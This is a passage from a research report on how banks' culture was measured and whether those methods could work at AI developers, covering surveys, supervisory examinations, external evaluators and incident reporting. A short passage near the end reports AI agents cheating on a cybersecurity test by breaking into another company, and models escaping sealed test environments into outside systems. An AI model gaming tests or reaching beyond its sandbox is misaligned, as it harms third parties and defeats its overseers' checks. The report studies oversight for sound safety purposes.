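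The researchers randomly assigned 44 teams to one of two kinds of meeting, and 43 of them took part. Control teams spent an hour discussing a problem together. In the other teams, members first spent ten minutes in breakout rooms with one or two randomly chosen colleagues, then brought their ideas to the whole team. The researchers recorded and transcribed the meetings, and everyone filled in a short survey at the end.

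| Outcome | Control teams | Breakout-room teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per participant | About 1 | About 1 |
| Share of ideas that were new to the meeting | 46% | 56% |
| Leader's average rating of the ideas, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Psychological safety | Lower | Higher |

Psychological safety is the belief that one can raise a concern or propose an idea without being punished. The BSB called the differences in safety and in the leaders' ratings significant, but its account gives neither standard errors nor the size of the gain in safety. With 43 teams split evenly, a half-point gap in ratings would normally be significant only if their standard deviation was below about 0.8. The gap was therefore probably at least 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large, though a trial this small may well overstate it.

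Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the improvement to the breakout rooms. The leaders did not know that other teams were holding a different kind of meeting, so they had little reason to adjust their ratings to suit the researchers. But the ideas they heard from the breakout rooms had already been discussed and summarised, which may have made them sound better. The BSB also thought that people felt safer because ideas were presented as the group's rather than one person's.

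That protection might help someone who wants to question a risk model. It would do less for an employee who suspects a colleague of fraud if that colleague, or a friend of the colleague, is in the same breakout room. The trial measured proposals for improvement at the end of a single meeting and did not test whether people later reported misconduct.

Another experiment tested challenge more directly. *Five Ways Leaders Can Get People to Speak Up*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that team leaders at a financial institution deliberately argued for a flawed idea in 43 live meetings without telling their teams. The researchers analysed more than 1,500 conversational turns to see who objected, who kept quiet and what the leader had done beforehand. Imperial Business School's *Facilitating Constructive Challenge* describes a field experiment with the BSB and an investment bank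 in a risk and compliance setting. The partners and the number of meetings suggest that these were the Citi teams again.

Like the fake rogue trade that one bank planted, this tested what staff actually did. The researchers' advice to leaders, such as asking better questions, rests on weaker evidence, because leaders who ask good questions may already have teams used to disagreeing with them. To isolate the effect of the questions, the researchers would have had to randomly choose which leaders asked them.

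### Speak Up Guardians at HSBC

HSBC and the BSB tried a more ambitious programme in the bank's UK branches, modelled on the National Health Service's "Freedom to Speak Up Guardians", who help staff to raise concerns. Over 15 months, volunteers acted as guardians whom colleagues could approach in confidence, and about twice as many people came forward as the bank had hoped. A branch manager explained on the FSCB website that the guardians had short monthly training sessions and could take difficult cases to designated senior managers.

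The bank surveyed employees at the start, middle and end. In another piece for the FSCB, its head of employee insights wrote that the guardians had "made a positive difference to those who have been involved with the programme". She concluded that such a programme works only if people genuinely engage with it.

HSBC and the BSB called this a behavioural trial, but their published accounts mention no random assignment or control group and give no effect size. Employees who chose to get involved may already have been more willing to speak up, or may have had more supportive managers. Comparing them with other staff would then make the programme look effective even if it had achieved nothing. HSBC could have separated the programme's effect from these differences by introducing guardians in a random half of its branches and comparing all staff in both halves, whether or not they had spoken to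 a guardian.

### Connecting experiments with survey scores

The Citi trial is a reason to read culture surveys with caution. If ten minutes in a breakout room can raise people's sense of safety, their survey answers may reflect a recent meeting as well as their bank's lasting habits.

None of these experiments tested whether a bank's survey score predicts anything, and the BSB's evidence on that question remained correlational. In its closing review, the FSCB said initial results from its work with the Bank of England again linked favourable survey answers to lower prudential risk and better outcomes for customers, but it published no figures.

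Researchers could combine the two methods by picking business units with high and low survey scores, waiting a year, and then giving staff in both groups the coin-toss task. This would provide an outcome that the staff had not reported in the survey. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a win between the groups, they would need about 180 people in each, which is feasible in a large bank.

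Testing whether a better culture prevents misconduct would take a much larger trial. Suppose that one unit in ten has a serious breach each year and that a programme halves the rate. Researchers would need about 430 units with the programme and 430 without it to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement within a year. Trials of this size are possible. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety* describes one with more than 1,000 teams at the drug maker Sandoz. But that trial measured psychological safety, which researchers can do with a questionnaire. Breaches are harder to measure because a bank may take years to discover them.

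Researchers can get an answer more quickly with the coin toss, but cheating in it differs from most misconduct in banking. A banker who reports two extra wins takes a little money from a research budget, with no customer to deceive, no sales target to meet and no colleague who might notice.

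## Misconduct cases at banks whose culture had been examined

Banks rarely let researchers read their files on misconduct. Wieke Scholten, whose research shaped DNB's Integrity Climate instrument, saw some because she was a supervisor as well as a doctoral student. *Banking on team ethics* (Scholten, 2018) describes a 2015 report that she read during an examination of the culture at a bank with more than 50,000 employees. In it, the bank's legal and control staff told senior management about the lawsuits and investigations the bank was facing.

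The bank had more than 5,000 open legal matters, but 18 misconduct cases made up most of its legal risk. Fourteen of the 18, or 78 per cent, arose in investment banking. The BSB's survey covered this part of the industry least well, because too few firms ever qualified for a benchmark of markets staff. However, these were one bank's most expensive cases, so they are weak evidence of where misconduct is most frequent.

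### How the bank explained its own cases

The litigation report listed 14 findings from the bank's analysis of the 18 cases. Scholten sorted them by how much they explained.

| What the finding did | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Described the wrongdoing | 9 | Mis-selling, breaches of embargoes, unprofessional messages in chat rooms |
| Named a condition that allowed it | 4 | Inadequate controls, an overly complex structure |
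| Named a cause within the team | 1 | Conflict of interest |

A finding of "mis-selling" describes what happened in a case but not why. Weak controls explain how a trader could break the rules unnoticed, but not why the trader wanted to. Scholten concluded that the bank overlooked what went on inside its teams.

That conclusion is probably right, but the litigation report is not the best evidence for it. Its purpose was to tell executives how the cases stood, and lawyers have good reason to keep theories about causes out of a document that a court might order the bank to hand over. Scholten also sorted the findings alone, and some could fit in more than one group. A conflict of interest, for example, may come from how a bank designs a job as easily as from a team's habits.

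One of the cases involved a fraudulent trading scheme that resembled money laundering, and the bank offered its internal investigation of the case to supervisors as its best example. Investigators held 27 interviews and asked an average of 19 questions in each. About two of the 19 concerned relations within the team, its leadership or its attitude to mistakes and morals. Interviewees raised these subjects in about four of their 19 answers, and the investigators followed up only one of the four.

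Scholten counted a whole paragraph if any part of it touched on the team, and still only 17 per cent of the text qualified. There is no standard for what the figure should be, and investigators have to establish who did what before they ask why. But the investigators also usually moved on to something else when staff volunteered information about their team, which is harder to defend than the low percentage.

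Supervisors also showed little curiosity. Those responsible for the bank let Scholten read the litigation report at their premises for one day but refused to give her a copy. One asked irritably how much the analysis she had in mind would cost the bank.

### A model of the team

Scholten calls her model "Corrupting Barrels", a reply to the habit of blaming misconduct on a few bad apples. It has three layers, which Scholten thinks the team's leader strongly influences:

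- **Errors.** A team learns from mistakes if people accept that they will happen and also act on them. In a team that acts on mistakes but does not accept them, people get blamed and start to hide what went wrong. A team that accepts mistakes without acting on them is pleasant to work in but doesn't improve. A team that does neither denies that it makes any.
- **Inequality.** Differences in pay, promotion or treatment become dangerous when people think them unfair or envy their colleagues. Some may then break rules to get even.
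- **Moral climate.** People may fail to notice that a decision has a moral side, notice it and do nothing, or find excuses for what they want to do.

Scholten took these mechanisms from earlier psychological research, most of it done outside banking. At a second large bank, she tried to find out whether they could be used to identify risky teams.

Supervisors first asked that bank for information about behaviour in each team of a risky trading business, but it could not supply any. They also asked it to analyse the causes of its misconduct. It reported a number of incidents but did not explain how the teams had contributed. Scholten and her colleagues therefore investigated the teams' behaviour themselves.

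### Two trading desks

The supervisors chose two desks of seven people each in a business that handled very large transactions for clients from countries with high levels of corruption. The desks traded similar products in the same building under the same senior managers. The supervisors read documents, watched each desk for an hour, and held 15 interviews with team members, managers and control staff.

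Almost everyone on desk A was a man, nobody had left in two years, and colleagues described the team as a group of friends. Its head told the supervisors that he would like staff to thank him and bow their heads when he pointed out their errors. Traders there earned an average bonus of €15,375, compared with €4,000 on desk B. Desk B was quieter and mostly female. Its members forgave mistakes but had no organised way to learn from them.

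Scholten judged both teams to have a climate of moral neglect, largely because their members hardly mentioned the moral side of their work, even when she asked about it. She considered desk A riskier because of its members' fear of blame, their closeness and their authoritarian head.

Managers had already seen signs of trouble at desk A. Its members had spent too much on dinners and champagne, so a senior manager checked the desk head's expenses every six months. Management had also placed a trader it trusted beside the desk head, as "the conscience of the desk". Yet the senior manager still considered the desk head a "high potential" leader until the supervisors explained their concerns. The examination usefully changed how management understood the desk, but anyone with access to the expense claims could already have seen that it needed watching.

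The expenses are not an independent test of the model either, because Scholten heard about them in the same interviews she used to assess the team's climate. The bank gave her no systematic record of incidents on each desk. She also designed the model, led the examination and interpreted the answers, so her expectations could have affected the result at every stage.

### A survey that pointed both ways

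Scholten also tested a quicker method. She sent 27 statements to the 43 people on six trading desks, including A and B, and 32 replied. They answered on a nine-point scale, scored so that lower numbers meant more risk. Three of the average scores for desks A and B can be compared with her verdict on those desks.

| Scale | Desk A | Desk B | Desk that looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of rewards | 5.9 | 6.5 | A |
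| Fairness of leadership | 7.4 | 8.0 | A |
| Awareness of rules | 8.4 | 7.3 | B |

The results on two of the three scales are consistent with Scholten's examination. But there were only six replies from desk A and five from desk B, so one unhappy person could have moved a desk's average by a point or more. Scholten did not test the differences for statistical significance because the samples were too small.

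The largest gap was in awareness of rules, where the supposedly riskier desk scored higher. Scholten suggests that strict rules combined with an unfair leader may tempt people to retaliate by breaking them. That could be true, but she built the scale on the assumption that a low score signals danger. If a high score can signal danger too, almost any result would fit the model. Scholten also draws a sounder lesson from the survey, that knowing the rules does not make a team safe. All six desks scored highly, so a bank that asks its staff only whether they know the rules will hardly be able to tell its teams apart.

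Two other desks, D and E, scored 2.6 and 2.9 for fairness of rewards, far below A and B. A supervisor using this scale to decide where to look would have visited them first. Scholten recommended a closer look at the other desks, but she describes no examination of D or E as thorough as the one at A and B. It is therefore unknown whether resentment over rewards at D and E was a better warning sign than the champagne at desk A.

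Scholten acknowledges that this falls far short of predicting where misconduct will occur. That ability "would be worth gold", Scholten writes, but it would require a study that followed teams for years and recorded what they did.

### Ten trading cases

In *Safety culture in financial trading*, Leaver and Reader (2017) examined whether safety culture, a concept that investigators of industrial accidents use, could also explain failures on trading floors. They analysed ten notices in which the British regulator had set out why it was fining a bank. The cases included Libor rigging at Barclays, a rogue trader at UBS and the manipulation of currency markets at JPMorgan, with fines from £5.6 million to £222 million.

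Researchers took five aspects of safety culture from studies of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and health care, and marked every passage in the notices that concerned any of the five.

| Aspect of safety culture | Share of marked passages | Agreement between the two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 25% | 0.62 |
| Systems | 21% | 0.53 |
| Management's commitment to safety | 19% | 0.80 |
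| Handling of risk | 19% | 0.26 |
| Rules and training | 17% | 0.67 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In eight of the ten cases, Leaver and Reader judged that staff felt unable to speak up and that this had allowed the problem to develop. In all ten, the regulator criticised managers for not scrutinising trading enough. At UBS, for example, the operations staff who should have questioned the traders thought their job was to help them clear up discrepancies. Leaver and Reader also found that financial incentives had contributed to the misconduct in every case, although the research they started from generally left incentives out. A safety questionnaire copied from an airline would therefore omit an important influence on behaviour on a trading floor, the financial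 incentives.

These results fit what the BSB and DNB believed about silence and weak challenge. They are less reliable than they look, because the two researchers agreed poorly when they sorted passages into finer categories, including speaking up. Using regulators' notices as the source also affects the results. To fine a bank, the regulator usually has to show that its management or controls fell short, so a notice that criticised neither would be unusual. A bank where one dishonest trader had fooled a well-run department might never have received a notice.

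Leaver and Reader examined only trading floors where a scandal had occurred, and they chose one case of each type to get variety, so the ten cases are a poor guide to how common each weakness is. They argue that safety culture is a sensible way to describe such failures, but acknowledge that researchers have yet to show its predictive validity in trading.

### Penalties at banks in the BSB survey

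Both studies start with trouble at a bank and look back. Because the BSB lists its participants, readers can also start with its surveys and see what happened later at the same banks. The table lists the survey years from the UK Data Service guide alongside five penalties. The FCA imposed four, and a criminal court imposed the fifth, on NatWest, after the FCA prosecuted the bank.

| Bank | Years surveyed | What the bank did wrong | When | Penalty |
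|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatWest (RBS until 2020) | 2016–2020 | Failed to monitor a customer that deposited huge sums in cash | November 2012 – June 2016 | £264.8 million, December 2021 |
| Santander UK | 2016–2020 | Had weak money-laundering controls for business customers | December 2012 – October 2017 | £107.8 million, December 2022 |
| Barclays | 2016–2019 | Treated borrowers in arrears unfairly | April 2014 – December 2018 | £26.1 million, December 2020 |
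| HSBC | 2016–2022 | Treated borrowers in arrears unfairly | June 2017 – October 2018 | £6.3 million, May 2024 |
| Nationwide | 2016–2022 | Had weak controls against financial crime | October 2016 – July 2021 | £44 million, December 2025 |

The penalties came an average of about four and a half years after the misconduct ended, so matching survey scores to the dates of fines would lead to serious mistakes. NatWest's fine came after all five of its BSB surveys, but the offences ended on 23 June 2016, three days before the first round closed. The four later rounds therefore could not have forecast them.

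The misconduct at Santander and Barclays began before the BSB existed. It continued through two rounds of the survey at Santander and three at Barclays, so a poor score at either bank could have helped to expose the problem but not to predict it.

Only HSBC and Nationwide had a survey result from before the recorded start of the misconduct. The BSB surveyed HSBC in 2016, and its 2017 round closed on 7 June, around the time the failings began. Nationwide's first survey took place a few months before October 2016, the recorded start of its failings. The misconduct may still have begun before the surveys, because a regulator picks a period for which it can prove its case. Controls against financial crime usually weaken gradually, and Nationwide's had probably been weak for some time.

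### What the dates can and cannot establish

The cases show that taking part in the survey was no guarantee against misconduct, and nobody at the BSB had promised that it would be. Nationwide's failings continued while the BSB surveyed it five times. A director would have been wrong to take a respectable culture score as proof that the bank was in order.

The BSB never published the scores of individual banks, so these cases don't show whether its survey gave a warning. HSBC's 2016 score may have been very low, in which case its board had a warning and did not prevent what followed, but it could equally have been very high, in which case the survey missed a problem that was about to start.

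A bank's overall score might in any case have missed problems among the staff who deal with borrowers in arrears, because they are a small part of a large bank. The BSB gave boards results for separate business areas, but its standard categories for retail banking were branches, private banking, business banking and "other". Scholten's two desks differed sharply despite having the same senior managers, which suggests that the useful differences may be between groups with too few survey answers for the BSB to report their results.

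The NatWest case also raises doubts about how much a survey on speaking up can reveal. The bank's customer Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer and jeweller in Bradford, deposited about £365 million over roughly five years, including about £264 million in cash. According to the FCA, staff who handled the money reported their suspicions, mentioning the musty smell of the notes and the odd behaviour of the people who brought them in, but the colleagues responsible for investigating took no appropriate action. Those branch employees might truthfully have told a survey that they felt able to raise concerns. A question about whether the bank had acted on the last concern would have addressed the problem more directly. The BSB began asking about that in 2018, two years after the deposits ended.

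The large banks' records cannot show whether low scores went with misconduct, because all of these banks were penalised and there are none without a penalty to compare them with. The 2016 survey included the six biggest high-street lenders in Britain. Five are in the table, and the sixth, Lloyds, was fined £64 million in June 2020 for its treatment of mortgage customers in arrears between 2011 and 2015.

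Several of the small building societies in the survey would make poor substitutes. They have few customers and simple products, and a regulator with limited staff is less likely to open a case against them. A comparison between Nationwide and a society with a handful of branches would mostly reflect their difference in size.

The BSB's named scores could still have supported a better test. Large banks differ in how many customers they harm, how long the harm lasts and whether the bank or the regulator discovers it. Someone with the scores could have used the start and end dates in the regulator's notices to check whether banks with better results on speaking up had discovered their failings sooner. Six banks are far too few for a statistical answer, but following several business areas at each bank over the four to seven rounds it took part in might have shown whether the idea was worth pursuing.

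### ING and ABN AMRO

The two largest Dutch cases raise similar questions about DNB. In September 2018 ING agreed to pay €775 million to settle a criminal investigation into its failure to prevent money laundering between 2010 and 2016. Prosecutors found that the bank had put business ahead of compliance and had too few staff to check its customers. ABN AMRO settled for €480 million in April 2021 over similar failings between 2014 and 2020.

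DNB had been examining behaviour and culture since 2010, so the failings at both banks took place while its programme was running. Many of its examinations concerned the same weakness that the prosecutors described, a compliance department with too little influence. This looks more damaging for DNB than the British cases do for the BSB, because DNB could require a bank to deal with the risks it found and also supervised banks' compliance with anti-money-laundering law.

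DNB removes names from the cases it publishes, so readers cannot tell from them whether or when its examiners went to either bank, which groups they studied or what they concluded. The examiners may have studied a board's decisions about strategy and never met the people who checked customers. Or they may have found the same problems as the prosecutors did later, but failed to get the bank to change quickly enough.

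Even someone who could read the confidential files might not be able to tell whether an examination could predict a misconduct case. DNB mostly examines banks it is already worried about, so a red rating for ING or ABN AMRO might have added little to what the bank's ordinary supervisors knew.

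## Which methods would work at AI developers

Banks had regulators, enforcement records and a legal duty to answer questions long before anyone surveyed their culture. At the end of 2026, the companies that train the most capable AI models had much less of this. A European code mentioned risk culture, many companies had written safety policies, and one had given desks to six outside evaluators. Whether the banking methods could work at these companies depends on how many would take part, how candid their staff would be, what outsiders are allowed to see, and whether anyone records what later goes wrong.

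### Risk culture in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to count as a "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act.

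Signatories of the Code promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives seven examples of signs that a company has one. One is that anonymous surveys find staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Others include leaders who explain the framework to staff, internal reports that lead to action, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this culture as an addition to the formal structures that assign responsibility for risk.

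A signatory can therefore skip the survey. The Code contains no standard questions, minimum response rate or pass mark, and the measure on risk culture does not require a company to publish its staff's answers. Two developers could both run surveys and get results that can't be compared, because even small differences in wording can affect the answers. When the BSB changed one adjective in one of its statements, agreement fell by 15 points.

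A company can also adopt the right language without much effort. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is a draft policy for an imaginary developer. It is based mainly on the Code and includes a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. A template like this is a useful reminder of what to cover, but two companies could copy the same section and treat their staff very differently.

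### What developers have put in writing

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

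On the criterion for risk culture, eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less. Three did noticeably better.

| Company | What earned the credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Attention to risk in daily work, interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs, safety drills | 75% |
| Anthropic | Compulsory training in information security | 50% |
| xAI | A possible survey of employees about future developments in AI | 50% |

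None of this is a culture survey like the BSB's. The survey xAI might run would ask employees for predictions about the technology. That is sensible, but their answers would show little about whether they dare to disagree with their managers.

Scores for speaking up varied more. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each got 90 per cent, Microsoft and xAI got 75 per cent, and most of the others scored very low. Anthropic had promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its framework, protection from retaliation, and contracts that would not discourage them from raising safety concerns in public.

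Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and they acknowledge that a company's practice may be better or worse than its policy. A well-written framework, like a bank's statement of purpose, is weak evidence about the people who work under it. Some developers may have no framework to grade. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight developers with the Code's governance measures, lists frameworks for five but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

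METR, an outside organisation, used interviews and informal Slack polls to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though not to study its culture. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Meanwhile, the benchmark scores of the company's models were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things and need not match, but the first, like other self-ratings, may be inflated.

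### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication because they feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports. Whichever account is more accurate,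 a promise of independence was new. All 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded had scored zero for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

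On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two other tiers of evaluators with less access, the lower of which needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

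METR has since published several assessments of Anthropic, but they do not show how the new arrangement works, because METR agreed to do them earlier and on other terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

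In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Both companies also signed a White House accord in September that encourages developers to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its evaluators' findings could dismiss them.

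### A common survey

The BSB needed at least seven firms that met its standards before it could compare them, and it later lowered that minimum to five. Twelve companies had published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues graded them, so a benchmark would be possible if most of them joined. With only the five leading developers on their list (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), the benchmark would end if one left. Large banks left the BSB's survey when they chose to, and AI developers could do the same.

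The survey would also have to cover comparable people. Microsoft, Amazon and Google employ many people who do not work on advanced AI models, so a company-wide average would be a poor measure of the teams that train, test and release those models. Surveying only these teams would be fairer, but the groups would be much smaller.

Getting candid answers may be the harder problem. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, an employee who has followed the case might hesitate to tell an outside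 survey that managers had rushed a safety test. Any organisation running such a survey would need the company to promise staff in writing that answering it does not break their duty of confidentiality.

The Code gives the example of a survey that finds whether staff understand the safety framework. But people are poor judges of their own understanding, as the FCA found when it asked bank employees about conduct risk. A developer would learn more by asking questions with a right answer, such as who can stop a release or which test result would require stopping it. It could also ask, as the BSB did from 2018, whether staff had raised a concern in the past year and what happened next.

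Small teams create a further difficulty. Suppose that a developer has a safety team of 60 people and 24 of them reply, a response rate of 40 per cent. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error, when opinion is evenly divided, is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

where n is the number of replies and N the size of the team. The first two terms give 20 points for 24 replies. The last term corrects for the fact that 24 people are a large part of a team of 60, and it reduces the margin to about 16 points. If half of those who reply feel able to challenge their manager, the share in the whole team could be anywhere from 34 to 66 per cent.

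| Replies from a team of 60 | Response rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40% | 16 points |
| 30 | 50% | 13 points |
| 41 | 68% | 9 points |
| 47 | 78% | 7 points |

The team would need 41 replies to meet the BSB's limit of about 9 points for small firms, and 47 to meet its usual limit of about 7. Either would require a response rate far above any the BSB achieved.

As in the BSB's survey, non-response could cause a larger error than chance. With 24 replies, 12 of them favourable, the true favourable share of the team could be as low as 20 per cent if all 36 people who did not reply disagree, or as high as 80 per cent if they all agree. With 41 replies, 21 of them favourable, the possible range is still 35 to 67 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, but fear of answering could easily bias the result in one direction.

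In a team of 60, it might be simpler to interview everyone than to survey them. Two examiners, each holding three interviews a day, would finish in ten working days. Staff would lose their anonymity, which matters a great deal if they distrust senior management, but the examiners could ask them to explain their answers.

### On-site examination

DNB's examiners had legal powers, while the EU's Code of Practice gives authorities less access to companies' decision-making. Signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show the record to the EU's AI Office on request, but the Code does not provide for anyone to observe decisions being made.

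Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to an on-site examination. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave.

A security specialist says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure, and he expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. His objection is strong if the aim is to check everything, but it matters less for an examination like DNB's, in which a small team studies one group of people and one decision.

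The release of a new model is the natural decision to study at an AI developer. Examiners could read the test results and minutes, find out who objected and what happened to the objection, and attend the meeting at which managers approve the next release. Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50 per cent for describing how the company makes such decisions, so examiners would often have a written procedure to compare with what people did. For example, OpenAI's framework sets up a safety advisory group but lets the company's leaders decide without it. Examiners could ask how often the leaders have done so.

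The evaluators would also need other skills. Anthropic looks for technical experts who understand, for example, how a model might pretend to be safe during a test. Such experts may be no better than an ordinary bank supervisor at noticing that everybody defers to one person. DNB employed psychologists for that task. METR's approach to investigating incidents includes interviews with employees, so the two kinds of work could be combined.

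DNB keeps its reports confidential, while METR intends to publish its findings. Publication lets outsiders check the work, but staff may speak less freely if they expect to recognise themselves in the report. A report on how managers handled a disagreement should at least contain fewer secrets useful to a competitor than one on training methods. But METR is not allowed to see conversations with the company's lawyers, and a serious dispute about a release could easily involve lawyers.

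### Standard questions to management

The FCA's five conduct questions would be the easiest method to transfer. They require no minimum number of firms and no psychologists, and "catastrophic risk" can fairly easily replace "conduct risk" in the questions.

The fifth question, whether anything else the company does undermines its efforts to prevent harm, may be the most useful. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list constant haste among the recurring causes. At Chernobyl, they write, officials delayed a safety test until late at night so that the plant could keep supplying factories at the end of a quarter. They see the same danger in rapid product cycles and talk of an AI race, so a developer that answered the question honestly would have to discuss its release dates.

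No one currently has the authority to ask AI developers such questions. British banks answered the FCA because it supervised them. The AI Office could base similar questions on the commitments in the Code, but only for companies that had signed it. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and violating it can cost them up to $1 million each time, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

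Management's answers would also need checking. The 12 frameworks are in effect written answers to some of these questions, but nine of the 12 companies scored 25 per cent or less for saying who is responsible for which risk. The FCA learned much more from its roundtables with middle-ranking bank staff. Talking to ten engineers and researchers from each of 12 developers, 120 people in all, would take a small team a few weeks. The developers would have to agree to send them, and the conversations would work better without a manager in the room.

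### Unobtrusive indicators

Unobtrusive indicators come from existing records, so they avoid the problem of respondents who are afraid to answer honestly. AI developers don't file data comparable to the regulatory data behind the Bank of England's index, so at first the indicators would be useful mainly to a company's own board or to evaluators with access to its systems.

An AI developer's board could count how often a safety test finished after the decision it was supposed to inform, how long managers took to answer an internal report, how many launches they postponed because of an unresolved risk, and how many people left the safety team. Kroll and colleagues point out that software tools record every version of the code automatically, while the reasons for changing a goal or requirement usually end up in scattered notes, if they are recorded at all. A developer may therefore be able to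 trace exactly what its engineers changed without knowing why managers lowered a safety requirement.

Some of these counts would be as ambiguous as the FCA's figures on bullying. The Code treats active use of internal reporting channels as a healthy sign, but a sudden increase in reports could also mean more is going wrong. The number of postponed launches is also ambiguous, since a careful company that finds problems early may have nothing to postpone. Once managers know that the board counts late safety tests, they can schedule shorter tests.

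A test of behaviour avoids some of this. Like the bank that planted a fake rogue trade, a developer could plant an alarming but false test result and record who passed it on and how quickly. This would be easier to accept because software companies already practise chaos engineering, deliberately causing failures in running systems to see whether the systems and the people looking after them recover. The developer would need to make sure that nobody released or cancelled a real model because of the planted result.

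### Which outcomes to record

In banking, the outcome to predict was misconduct by the bank or its staff. In the incidents that alarmed people about AI developers in 2026, the software did something its makers had not intended. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems from test environments meant to be sealed. A staff survey cannot measure how a model behaves, but it might help to predict whether people will set up a test carelessly, ignore a warning or delay telling anyone.

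Broken safety commitments are therefore a natural outcome to record, but people will disagree about whether a commitment has been broken. Anthropic's framework includes an early-warning threshold for models that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same evidence and still could not settle whether the models had crossed it.

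Companies also write their own commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in parts of its framework between February and August 2025, which makes those commitments very hard to break. Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. Counting breaches would therefore favour companies that promise little. Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing a few basic commitments in advance and judging every company by them, whatever its current framework contains.

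Late disclosure is easier to define, because the Code of Practice gives signatories deadlines for a first report to the authorities.

| What the company's model was involved in | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to fundamental rights | 15 days |

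The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. A company that monitors its models badly may not notice for months and can still report on time. Researchers should record when the incident began, when the company found out and when it reported. The start date already belongs in the initial report, and companies must keep their incident records for at least five years. But the reports go to the authorities, so outsiders could do this only if the AI Office shared them.

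### Why an early statistical test would fail

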